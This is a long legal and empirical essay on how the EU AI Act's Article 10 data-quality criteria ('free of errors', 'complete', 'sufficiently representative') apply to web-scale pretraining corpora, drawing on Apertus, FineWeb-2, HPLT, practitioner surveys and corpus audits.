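Lawyers in many European countries distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. A courier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result, and breaks the agreement if the parcel doesn't arrive. A doctor usually owes effort, and has done nothing wrong if the patient dies despite competent treatment. An authority enforcing a duty of result would sample the training corpus and count the errors, while one enforcing a duty of effort would read records of what the provider checked and why it stopped checking.

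The qualifier suggests a duty of effort, and so does the reason for adding it, since nobody can sensibly owe a result that the legislators thought impossible. But the sentence describes the state of the data ("data sets shall be"), and paragraph 2 already covers the provider's conduct, including cleaning and looking for gaps. Paragraph 3 would add rather little if it only required effort. Parliament's "appropriately vetted" would have created a clear duty of effort, but negotiators did not keep it. The Council of the European Union's note also refers to a requirement to "ensure" that data are free of errors to the best extent possible, which is closer to the language of results.

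The most natural reading combines the two. The provider owes a result, namely the cleanest and most complete data that could reasonably exist for the purpose. This differs in practice from a pure duty of effort. A provider that works hard for a year with a poor filter may be in breach if a much better one was available. A provider that starts with very clean data may satisfy paragraph 3 with little work, but could still breach paragraph 2 if it never examined the data.

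An authority would need access to the data to check any kind of result. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments proposed such access, on a reasoned request and only after the authority had exhausted other reasonable ways to assess the system. Even with access, the authority would need some idea of how clean the data could have been.

### Two companies with the same corpus

Taken literally, "possible" covers anything physically achievable, including work far beyond what any developer does. For example, a developer could pay people to spend one minute on each of the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after the Olmo team's deduplication. This would take about 162 million hours, or a year for some 95,000 full-time staff, and cost over €3 billion at €20 an hour.

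A more realistic check would use a language model to look for factual errors in every document. At an assumed price of five cents per million tokens, one pass over Olmo's 5.93 trillion-token mix would cost about €300,000. A software group with a turnover of €10 billion and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million might each train a model on the unmodified corpus and sell a CV sorter built on that model. The check would cost the group 0.003% of its turnover and the start-up 6%.

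If "to the best extent possible" means whatever is technically possible, both companies are in breach, and they would still be in breach after paying for the check, because human readers could have found more. If it means what each company can afford, the group has probably broken the law, while the start-up may have complied, even though its corpus is identical. A nurse would then have weaker protection when a small company's product sorts her application, and a large company could lower its obligations by moving the work to a small subsidiary.

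The state of the art is a better measure because it holds both companies to the same standard. Both would have to run the check if competent developers generally accepted it as good practice, and neither would otherwise. JoyAI-LLM Flash already reports using language models to score documents for factual accuracy, but a few examples don't show that the practice is generally accepted. Cost still matters indirectly, since a method that hardly anyone can afford is unlikely to become normal. As prices fall, the duty would become stricter for everyone.

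The Act supports this reading well. The French presidency moved a reference to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into Article 8 so that it would apply to all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and the final Act keeps such a reference there. When legislators wanted to make allowances for small companies, they generally did so explicitly. The Council of the European Union's redraft let them submit simpler documentation, and Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the near-final text, contains similar allowances in the rules on fines. The maximum for most breaches by providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. The maximum fine would therefore be €300 million for the group and €150,000 for the start-up.

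The largest possible fine for the start-up is half the price of the check, so a fine alone would give it little financial reason to comply, although authorities can also issue warnings and take non-monetary measures. When setting a fine, authorities consider the company's size, whether it acted negligently, and its responsibility in light of the technical and organisational measures it took. Evidence of effort could therefore reduce a penalty even if Article 10(3) imposes a duty of result. Negotiators removed a line that had placed breaches of Article 10 by EU institutions in the same band of fines as prohibited practices, which suggests they came to see data failures as less serious.

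The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on knowing the state of the art. Most leading developers publish little about their data, so an authority may be unable to tell whether a company has fallen behind. The measure also gives companies no reason to start looking for a type of error that the whole industry neglects.

If Article 10 applies to the pretraining corpus, the choice of measure also matters for a firm that licenses its model from a supplier. The firm cannot correct the corpus, so if "possible" means possible for that firm, the qualifier excuses nearly every error and gap. Firms would then face less legal risk when their suppliers gave them less access. Judging the corpus by the state of the art would avoid this, because the firm would have to choose a model whose data met the common standard.

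### What practitioners do now

Two studies from the University of Amsterdam give some idea of how companies handle data quality in practice. For *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries, in jobs ranging from data labelling to product management. They recruited respondents in November 2024 through contacts at more than 50 organisations and through online communities, and asked them to pass the survey on. The questions covered everyday work and did not mention legal obligations, since people may be reluctant to admit that they do not comply. Respondents could select several answers.

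| Answer | Share of respondents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in missing values | 66% | 59–72% |
| Aligns data with the project's goals | 54% | 47–61% |
| Verifies accuracy and reliability | 50% | 43–57% |
| Has problems with missing critical values | 43% | 36–50% |
| Has problems with lack of documentation | 41% | 34–48% |
| Has problems with incorrect values | 33% | 27–40% |
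| Has problems with biased data | 30% | 24–37% |

The first three answers correspond roughly to completeness, relevance and freedom from errors. Only half of the respondents reported checking accuracy, and those who did said that exhaustive checks take a lot of resources, so teams often check selectively. Some of the others may have colleagues who check it. Even so, if general practice determined the state of the art, the standard would not be very high.

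The most common activity can bring the two criteria under the qualifier, completeness and freedom from errors, into conflict. Teams often fill gaps by imputation, estimating a plausible value from the rest of the data. If an applicant's form lacks a year of qualification, the program might enter the year typical for someone of that age. The record is then complete, but the year may be wrong.

When asked why they address data problems, 68% of respondents cited the effect on model performance. A team with this motive will tend to stop cleaning once its scores stop improving, which may be well before the data meets the "best extent possible" standard. Teams that worked on fair representation were also more likely to report biased data as a problem (a correlation of 0.58). Teams probably take up this work where bias is already visible, so Wang and colleagues are right not to conclude that it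 is useless.

On average, people who worked with legal colleagues knew of 3.8 aspects of the rules on personal data, compared with 1.9 for the rest. This difference may partly reflect employer size, since larger companies have more lawyers. Even specialists can omit the qualifier "to the best extent possible". The team's table of legal requirements lists error-free data as an unqualified duty under Article 10(3), although their discussion gives the full wording.

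The survey's sample and questions limit how far it applies here. Almost 30% of respondents came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and many of their systems may not be high-risk. The questions concerned machine learning in general, where a team often knows its data quite well, so the results provide little direct evidence about pretraining corpora.

For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten had technical jobs, many of them in finance, and four did compliance work in auditing. They described their own work and said how their teams would respond to three invented situations, in which a model performed badly for some groups, a useful data set had unclear origins, or an audit was approaching.

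Most participants knew data protection law well and the AI Act less well. Several said they would refuse to use the data set of unclear origin until someone had established how it was collected. One admitted their team might try it anyway to see whether it helped. Another said fixing poor results for a subgroup becomes "a negotiation rather than a quality decision" when the business wants to launch. No participant's organisation had a unified bias-testing tool that would satisfy Article 10.

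Record-keeping was a particular weakness. One engineer could show an auditor "what we tested last month" but not what had happened at every step. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report explaining the team's technical work in plain language. Wang, Groth and colleagues had only 14 participants and no access to their systems, so they cannot show how common these problems are. But the accounts suggest that a duty of effort would not be easy to meet, because a company that cannot reconstruct its work will struggle to prove that it did enough.

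The developer of a web-scale model may be better placed than a bank to show how it cleaned its data. The developer does most of the cleaning with code, which can be kept and run again, and the Olmo team has published the code for every stage. An authority could see exactly which rules removed which pages, but it would still have to judge how many errors remained in the pages that passed.

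## "Representative" and "complete": whom and what a web corpus leaves out

An authority that has a developer's cleaning code can see which pages the developer removed. To judge whether the remaining pages are representative, it must first decide what they ought to represent. Whether a data set is representative depends on its target population, meaning the people, texts or situations it is supposed to stand for. The hospital firm's 40,000 applications may represent applicants to Portuguese hospitals well but applicants to Estonian hospitals badly.

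Article 10 does not specify which population the data must represent. For a system that sorts CVs, the article's references to purpose, people and setting point to the job applicants whose CVs it will sort. Those references give much less guidance on a pretraining corpus, which contains hardly any job applications.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word "representativeness" from nineteenth-century statistics to AI research and find that it has never had one precise meaning. Three of the meanings they discuss could apply to Article 10.

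**Proportional match** means that each group that matters has about the same share of the data as of the target population. The statistician Anders Kiaer proposed this kind of sample in 1895 and described it as an "approximate miniature" of the population. No sample can match the population in every respect. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a million combinations, and the hospital firm has only 40,000 applications, so someone has to choose which characteristics to match.

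A dataset can also be representative in the sense that it has enough examples of each group for the model to learn from, or for a tester to measure how well the system treats that group. Suppose one applicant in a thousand trained as a nurse in Ukraine. A proportional set of 40,000 applications has 40 of them. If the system wrongly rejects four of the 40, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 19%. With 400 such applicants and the same 10% error rate, the range narrows to between 7% and 13%. To get 400, the firm would have to collect far more of these applications than their share of the applicant pool. Chasalow and Levy point out that "representation bias" can mean either that a dataset departs from the population's proportions or that it has too few cases of a group, so correcting one failure may produce the other.

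**Coverage** means that the data include every kind of case the system will handle, however rare. For a CV sorter, these might include scanned documents, long career breaks and CVs that switch between two languages. Article 10(4), on the setting in which the system will be used, comes closest to this meaning.

The word "sufficiently" fits the last two meanings better, because under both a provider can reach a point where it has done enough. A proportional match still matters in test data, because a firm needs a sample with the right mix of applicants to estimate the overall error rate. It is much harder to see why training data should have that mix if a different one would serve every group better.

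Whether data are representative also depends on the period of the target population, and data that are accurate about the past can be the wrong basis for a decision today. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from sources such as the 1870 census. Campaigners answered that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures.

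### Complete records and complete data sets

A single record is complete if every field that should have a value has one, but it can be unclear whether a missing value is an error. Wang and colleagues give the example of a missing zero in medical data, which might mean a healthy measurement or a data entry mistake. In a nurse's job application, a blank end date might mean that she still holds the job or that she forgot to enter the date.

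For a web page, the equivalent question is whether the corpus has kept the whole text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, built by a European academic consortium. Fluent speakers of 23 languages inspected random documents, 348 per language on average, and marked those with faults such as truncated text, leftover menus and badly separated headings. They found such faults in 29–43% of English documents, 30–44% of Portuguese ones and 0–3% of German ones (95% confidence intervals). Only some of these documents will have lost text. The inspectors also applied some categories very differently. For example, one Czech speaker judged 34% of texts unnatural and another 1%.

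A data set as a whole is complete if it contains every case it should. The hospital firm can check this by comparing its files with the hospitals' registers of applications. The web has no such register, so a developer can only check whether the corpus contains the kinds of text that the purpose requires. Completeness then means the same as coverage.

This overlap causes a legal problem because the two criteria have different qualifiers. Suppose a corpus has enough text about Estonian nursing, but the provider could easily have found more. The corpus is "sufficiently" representative, but it isn't complete "to the best extent possible". If both criteria governed coverage, the provider would always have to meet the stricter one, and "sufficiently" would have little effect. It therefore makes more sense to treat missing kinds of text as a question of representativeness, and to reserve completeness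 for missing values and for records that the provider knows should be there.

### Estonian in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens

Suppose the hospital firm wants to sell its CV sorter in Estonia, and builds it on Apertus, an open language model from a group of Swiss universities and research centres. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens and gave about 40% of the data to languages other than English. Most of that text came from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages in which Estonian accounts for 0.21% of documents. If Estonian has the same share of Apertus's non-English tokens, the corpus contains:

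15 trillion × 0.40 × 0.0021 = 12.6 billion tokens of Estonian

That is 0.084% of the corpus. The estimate is rough, since Estonian pages may be longer or shorter than average. Whether 0.084% is representative depends on the target population.

English makes up 55% of the tokens in HPLT 3.0 and 78% in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 together. If Estonian makes up 0.21% of the non-English tokens, its share of all web text is between 0.05% and 0.09%.

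*EU residents.* About 1 million of the EU's 450 million residents speak Estonian as their first language, or 0.22%.

*Expected users.* Assume that 90% of applicants to Estonian hospitals apply in Estonian.

| Target population | Estonian share of target | Tokens needed for a proportional match | Verdict on 12.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.05–0.09% | 7–14 billion | Matches |
| EU residents | 0.22% | 33 billion | Has under two-fifths of what it needs |
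| Expected users | 90% | 13.5 trillion | Has about a thousandth of what it needs |

The first verdict is almost guaranteed, because the developers took their non-English text from the web in its natural proportions. Comparing that text with the web is close to comparing it with itself.

The third is impossible to satisfy, because nobody has close to 13.5 trillion tokens of Estonian. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models trained on 6.11 trillion tokens, of which 7.8 billion were Estonian, 5.0 billion Latvian, 1.6 billion Maltese and 0.6 billion Irish. If Article 10 required pretraining data to match a system's users in proportion, no one could lawfully use a large model to build a high-risk system for speakers of a small language. The firm could reasonably aim for that match in its own applications and test data instead.

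Making a corpus representative of EU residents, perhaps the fairest target for a European law, would not particularly favour small languages. Germany and Austria have about a fifth of the EU's residents, but German makes up under 4% of Apertus's corpus by the same estimate, so German falls further short of its population share than Estonian does. In the *MrBERT* data, German has 22 times as many tokens as Estonian, but around 90 times as many people live in Germany and Austria as speak Estonian. Giving Estonian the same number of tokens per person as German would remove about three-quarters of the Estonian tokens.

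For Estonian nurses, it is more useful to ask whether the model has seen enough Estonian text and whether that text covers their work. At 800 tokens per CV, 12.6 billion tokens equals nearly 16 million CVs, which is probably plenty for learning grammar and common vocabulary. The total doesn't show how much of the text concerns hospitals, but the firm could rebuild the corpus from the developers' published scripts and search it, as it could search Olmo's.

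A provider could make almost any corpus look representative by choosing the target population after seeing the data. The duty in Article 10(2) to state assumptions about the data offers some protection against this. An authority could ask for that statement and check whether it names the people the system will affect.

### Whose writing the web contains

Common Crawl aims to make its crawls as representative as possible of the open web, but acknowledges that they have always been biased towards English. According to its statistics pages, highly ranked sites also tend to be underrepresented, because the crawler obeys websites' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

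Measurements of the English share vary widely. The first four rows below come from Oepen and colleagues, and the last from W3Techs (2026), a survey company.

| Source | English share |
|---|---|
| HPLT 2.0 | 35% of tokens |
| MADLAD-400 | 38% of tokens |
| HPLT 3.0 | 55% of tokens |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | 78% of tokens |
| Websites, June 2026 | 49.7% of sites |

All four corpora come from web crawls, so much of the difference must come from how the developers chose and processed the pages. In HPLT 3.0, for example, Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. An English page that appears in ten crawls can therefore remain in the corpus ten times, while an Estonian one should remain only once. The consortium's previous release removed near-copies the same way for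 all languages, so the change probably explains part of the rise from 35% to 55%.

Nobody has a full count of pages by region. Common Crawl estimates pages' origins from the endings of their web addresses, such as .ee for Estonia, but this method cannot locate pages whose addresses end in .com or .net.

The kind of text also differs between languages. Oepen and colleagues found that news reports and descriptions written to sell something were the most common types in the larger European languages. In up to 25 of the smaller language sets, many of them African, more than half of the documents came from Bible websites. A model trained on such a set might produce correct sentences in the language after training on almost no text in it about hospitals, wages or job interviews.

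A web corpus can contain less text in some small languages than its labels suggest. Inspectors found that 66–75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, as were 19–31% of those labelled Asturian, often Spanish. A provider that counted tokens by label would overstate how much text it had in both languages.

These measurements describe web pages, but the groups that matter most under Article 10 are groups of people, defined by characteristics such as sex, age, disability and ethnic origin. Web pages seldom record these details about their authors. Developers can estimate how much of a corpus is in Portuguese, but they have no comparable way to find out how much of it older nurses wrote.

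### What filters remove

Filtering can change whose writing a corpus contains even if nobody intends it to. The makers of C4, an early corpus of English web text, deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated each page's dialect and found that this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in White American English. The filter also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

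Most developers now use trained classifiers, which assess a whole document and so should make fewer crude mistakes. They can still misclassify text about prejudice or abuse as prejudiced or abusive. The developers of Apertus trained classifiers in nine languages on examples labelled for racial, sexual or religious bias, bias about disability, and violence or abuse. They counted an example as toxic if it scored above zero on any of these, then removed the 5% of documents in each language that the classifiers rated most toxic. A nurse's account of racist abuse by patients might well score highly, since it contains the abuse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the distribution of scores for each language but no breakdown by subject or author, so it is unclear whether the classifiers repeat the pattern that Dodge and colleagues found.

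A second filter favoured structured, knowledge-rich text. The Apertus developers applied it to the 20 largest languages besides English, keeping the best-scoring third of documents and later only the best tenth. They did not filter smaller languages for quality or toxicity, because there was too little text to spare. A chatty forum post by a German nurse is therefore less likely to be in the corpus than a similar one by an Estonian nurse. The Estonian text will be more varied, but it will probably also contain more low-quality and toxic material.

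### Duties to leave data out

So far the gaps have come from the web or from developers' choices. Other laws require developers to leave text out.

EU copyright law allows organisations to copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them by computer. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that research organisations may do this for scientific research on anything they can lawfully access. Copyright holders can prevent others from doing so by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form, such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit. A university and a company could therefore face different limits on the same pages. *PETLP* adds that it remains unclear whether these exceptions cover AI training.

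Many websites began to refuse AI crawlers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that over the following year robots.txt files came to restrict at least 5% of all tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) gives a range of 5–7% for C4 and two other corpora in April 2024. It also reports that applying the restrictions in force in January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web pages, removed 8% of its tokens. Because the corpora differ, these figures do not establish a steady rise.

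The lost pages are not a random sample. The 20 websites that lost the most documents mainly publish news, science and technology, or health information. Their removal slightly reduced the share of news articles and science writing in the corpus and slightly increased the share of personal blogs.

These restrictions are fairly easy to reconcile with the duty of completeness, because "possible" presumably means lawfully possible. The other two criteria have no such exception. If opt-outs removed so much medical text that a corpus was no longer sufficiently representative for a hospital system, copyright would not excuse the provider, who would have to buy a licence, find other text or limit the system's purpose.

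The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when anyone can read them online. It also requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. For example, Oh and colleagues note that the regulation does not allow researchers to copy an entire forum just in case some posts prove useful.

Data minimisation and completeness need not conflict when a system has a clear purpose. The hospital firm should collect all the data it needs to sort applications and no more, so its purpose sets both the minimum and the maximum. Customers might use a general-purpose model for anything, so almost any personal detail could help make its corpus complete, but hardly any is strictly necessary.

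People can also object to the processing of their data and, under certain conditions, have it erased. One person's request barely affects the composition of a corpus, but if members of one group made such requests more often than other people, later versions would contain less and less of that group's data. Deleting a page doesn't change a model already trained on it.

Small deletions often do no harm. The Apertus developers replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, so the affected pages are incomplete as records. But a system that sorts CVs doesn't need strangers' bank details, so the data are no less complete for that purpose.

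**Illegal content.** Developers must remove material such as images of child sexual abuse, and for most purposes its absence does not make a corpus incomplete. The exception is a system meant to recognise such material, which needs examples of it. The system's provider would need legal authority to hold those examples, and Article 10 does not supply it.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

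Data protection law can also prevent a provider from checking whether its data are representative. Suppose the hospital firm wants to know whether its applications include enough from Roma nurses, and whether its system rejects them too often. It would first have to know which applicants are Roma. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, along with health, religion and political opinions, and prohibits using such data unless an exception applies.

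Article 4a of the AI Act makes a narrow exception that permits the use of such data against bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the provider of a high-risk system may use the data only to the extent strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not address the bias effectively.

The firm might begin with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If these were not enough, perhaps because the bias arises from a combination of school, address and work history, the firm could ask a sample of real applicants about their ethnic origin. It would have to protect the answers, for instance by replacing names with codes, and control and record who could see them. It could not pass the answers to other parties, and would have to delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. Article 10(1) includes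 these conditions in its quality criteria, so a firm that ignored them might breach both articles.

Guessing applicants' ethnic origin from their names would not avoid these rules. Oh and colleagues report that, under rulings of the EU's highest court, data can count as sensitive merely because someone could infer a protected characteristic from it, even if the inference is wrong.

The exception is much less useful for a pretraining corpus. Web pages rarely state their authors' ethnic origin, so a developer would have to infer it for an enormous number of people. This would be hard to defend as strictly necessary if tests of the finished model could reveal the same bias. Labelling a small sample of pages is easier to justify, though the labels would still be guesses.

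Legislators argued over how far the exception should go. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the European Commission's 2025 proposal would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data for this purpose, with safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that such use should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reports. The final wording keeps "strictly necessary" for high-risk systems. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, still finds that the new law "weakens or complicates" the safeguards on sensitive data. Other protections remain because the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected, although Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 4a is one of only two exceptions to that rule.

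### Apertus and the cost of opt-outs

Apertus is a good test of whether a developer can respect other people's rights and still cover many languages, because its makers tried to do both and published their methods. They designed their filters to comply with the data provisions of the AI Act and similar laws, though the Act's quality criteria do not apply to model providers as such.

The developers took the million English-language domains and the million other domains that contributed the most text, and downloaded each one's robots.txt file in January 2025. If a site blocked any crawler on a list of AI crawlers, they removed all its pages from crawls going back to 2013, even if the site had allowed crawling at the time. They kept pages from sites whose file they could not obtain. The filter removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. The non-English losses were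 concentrated in the larger European languages, and Estonian probably lost very little.

An opt-out removes a website from the corpus, but not every copy of its articles. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with the *New York Times*. Respecting opt-outs reduced the share of such documents only from 0.35% to 0.27%, largely because other websites had republished the newspaper's text.

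No one has trained a second Apertus that includes the pages its developers removed, so the best evidence on how much such removals hurt performance comes from small models. Fan and colleagues, many of whom also worked on Apertus, trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one on a corpus that respected opt-outs and the other on a corpus that did not. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without opted-out pages averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. This lead comes entirely from one test of working out what pronouns refer to, on which the scores were 57.5 and 52.2. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 41.4 to 41.1, and both differences are too small to matter.

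The team then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, and the average barely changed, at 42.6. Republished articles and other sources seem to have made up for most of the loss. The models trained without opted-out data did somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead them.

Medicine was the main exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical websites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version of the experiment, the first score fell slightly and the second rose by less than a point. The effect is modest and somewhat uncertain, but medicine is the subject a hospital system most needs. Fan and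 colleagues leave open whether larger models would lose more, and whether the gap will widen as more sites opt out.

FineWeb-2, which is part of Apertus's training corpus, covers 1,811 languages, but the 40 largest account for 97.6% of its documents. The other 1,771 share 2.4%, or roughly 1% of Apertus's whole corpus. They average about 62,000 documents each, and many must have far fewer. Of the EU's official languages, only Irish and Maltese fall outside the top 40. The developers later used examples in 149 languages to teach the model to respond to users, which may help some of the smaller languages more than their share of the corpus suggests.

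The developers also collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text, including court decisions and parliamentary debates, but left it out of pretraining to keep the process as neutral as possible. Neutral here means that the corpus follows the web and favours no country, so Swiss residents are not its target population even though it was made in Switzerland. A hospital in Zurich that wanted a CV sorter could add the Swiss text itself, because the developers have published it.

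## "Free of errors" when the data are ordinary writing

Suppose the hospital firm discovers that 300 of its 40,000 applications are labelled as rejections although the hospital hired the nurse. These labels are plainly errors, because a right answer exists and they contradict it. The firm can check the hospitals' records, correct the labels and report that 0.75% of them were wrong.

Labelled data are not always this easy. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of a collection of documents that came out of litigation. Non-specialists had assigned the categories retrospectively, and nobody had defined the boundaries between them. Software for finding label errors usually trains a model on the labels and flags any label to which the model gives a low probability. This catches occasional slips, but if the labellers made the same mistake throughout, the model learns the mistake and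 the software misses it.

Pretraining text mostly has no labels. The right answer is the next token that the writer used, so if a web page claims that garlic cures pneumonia, "pneumonia" is the correct continuation of "garlic cures". The standard for "free of errors" has to come from outside the text. If it were enough for each page to be an accurate record of what somebody wrote, every web corpus would qualify, even one made of scrambled menu text, and legislators can't have meant that.

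### Eight things that might count as errors

| Possible error | Example | What a checker needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A page gives the wrong dose of a painkiller | The facts |
| Outdated statement | A page explains how nurses registered in 2009 | The facts at a stated date |
| Broken extraction | Menu text interrupts an article | The original page |
| Wrong language tag | A Serbian page is in the Bosnian set | Someone who reads both languages |
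| Duplicate | One press release appears 400 times | The rest of the corpus |
| Leaked test question | An exam question appears with its answer | The test that developers will use |
| Illegal content | An image shows child abuse | The law, and lists of known images |
| Planted document | Someone writes pages to manipulate a model | The author's intention |

Broken text extraction and wrong language tags are the safest defects to count as errors. The developer's own software causes them, and they make the corpus misrepresent its source, so an authority could call them errors without asking what the data are for. False and outdated statements best fit the ordinary meaning of "error", but they are much harder to find, and some of them belong in the corpus.

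The word "errors" fits duplicates, leaked test questions, illegal content and planted documents less well. A duplicate is as accurate as the original, but it makes the model train on the same text too often. A leaked question may be correct. It mainly damages the test, because the developer can no longer tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. A photograph of abuse is a true record of a crime, even though possessing it is illegal. Someone can manipulate a model with true sentences, for instance by publishing thousands of accurate pages that all mention one recruitment agency. Article 15 of the AI Act deals separately with attacks on training data, so a provider of a high-risk system is still responsible for planted documents even if they don't count as "errors".

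### A novel, a forum, a guideline and a chat

Whether a false or outdated statement is an error depends on what the system is for. A corpus might contain a novel in which a nurse poisons her patients, a forum where users blame an ethnic group for a pandemic, a treatment guideline that doctors replaced in 2019, and a chat full of spelling mistakes.

| Document | General chatbot | Medical tool | Hate-speech detector |
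|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Not an error | An error if it reads like a case report | Useful, if a character's insults have the right label |
| Conspiracy forum | False, but the chatbot may need to recognise the claims | An error if the tool repeats the claims as fact | Among the most useful data |
| Superseded guideline | Not an error if the date is clear | A dangerous error in advice on treatment | Irrelevant |
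| Misspelt chat | Useful, because users write like this | Useful, except where it garbles a drug's name | Useful, because people misspell slurs to avoid detection |

The old guideline in the medical tool is the clearest error in the table, but even whether that counts as an error depends on the task. A tool that summarises old patient files needs data on what doctors recommended in 2015, or it may label treatment that was normal at the time as negligence. The misspelt chat is mostly useful, but a typing mistake of a few letters can matter a great deal. For example, it can confuse hydroxyzine, which treats itching, with hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure.

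A downstream provider can choose one column and judge the documents by it, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to serve all the columns at once, so it has no single answer to whether the forum is an error.

Under a narrower definition that doesn't depend on purpose, a document contains an error if the corpus misstates what the document is. With its date attached, the guideline is a true record of earlier practice. If the extraction software drops the date, the same sentences become false advice about the present, whatever the product. A chapter of the novel without its title might be mistaken for a news report. The law could reasonably require developers to preserve dates, sources and genres, and an authority could check compliance by comparing a sample of documents with the original pages. Most falsehoods would remain in the corpus, and the provider of the medical tool would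 have to deal with those that matter for medicine.

### Audits of web text

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known audit of multilingual corpora, *Quality at a Glance*. They recruited 51 volunteers to check samples, usually of 100 lines, from 205 language-specific collections in five public data sets. The volunteers marked each line as acceptable, in the wrong language or not language at all (a string of product codes, for example). In the three data sets that pair sentences with their translations, they also marked wrong translations.

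| Data set | Type | Acceptable, each language counted equally | Acceptable, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Single language | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | Single language | 72% | 93% |
| ParaCrawl | Translations | 76% | 83% |
| CCAligned | Translations | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | Translations | 24% | 51% |

In 87 of the 205 collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was. Much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana. The last two columns differ because the big languages are much cleaner and hide the state of the small ones. A provider could truthfully report a 7% error rate for mC4 as a whole, even though the text in a small language might be mostly unusable.

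Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately focused on the smallest languages, so none of these percentages is an unbiased estimate for a whole data set. Some volunteers also judged languages they did not speak. On a sample of CCAligned, these volunteers' judgments of whether text was acceptable matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time. A sample of 100 lines is enough to show that a collection is mostly junk, but it would miss most rare faults.

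The volunteers checked the language, not whether the statements were true. One line gives the local time in Sarasota as 89 minutes, but it would count as acceptable in a single-language corpus because it is good English. An English sentence naming Boris Johnson as British prime minister was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both statements were true in 2021, but the pair was an error because one does not translate the other. This kind of audit also would not record that both statements are now out of date.

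Publishing an audit does not repair the data. Kreutzer and colleagues released their annotations and urged developers to read a sample before using or releasing a corpus. Five years later, *MameLoshnLM* (2026) reports that only 42.2% of the documents in mC4's Yiddish collection are genuine, high-quality Yiddish, and introduces a new corpus in response. For Lombard, a language of northern Italy and Switzerland, *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) cites two earlier audits in which only 12% and 12.8% of the data were correct.

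In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tried a cheaper method on the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, the collection that supplied most of Apertus's non-English text. They gave an AI agent tools for counting, searching and sampling 26.5 million documents and asked it to find systematic defects, without telling it what kinds to expect. The agent had to express each finding as a rule that a computer could run on the whole corpus. A native speaker then labelled a mix of documents selected by the rules and documents chosen at random, without knowing which were which.

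The agent's largest find was a content farm, a network of machine-generated pages on free hosting sites. It contained 1,408,437 documents, which made up 5.32% of the Slovak collection and 12.3% of its words. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages to be junk or not Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 random documents. With so few labels, the farm could plausibly contain anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 million bad pages. The agent also found adult spam and Czech pages labelled as Slovak. One suspected farm of machine translations was mostly acceptable, with one bad document in 14.

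FineWeb-2's filters let the content farm through. Its pages were clearly in Slovak and had no near-copies, so they looked better than real writing by the usual measures. When Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter thresholds for language and duplication, 86.6% of the farm passed, compared with 52.0% of everything else. Tightening the filters would therefore have raised the farm's share of the corpus.

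Each run of the agent cost less than $3, and the resulting rules scan the collection in under a second. Šuppa and colleagues released the rules with a program that lists the documents to remove. The agent was not needed to find the farm, since a model that simply read 300 random documents also found it. But at that cost, a developer would struggle to argue that such a check is impossible. The audit covered only one language, one person did the labelling, and nobody measured how many defects the rules missed.

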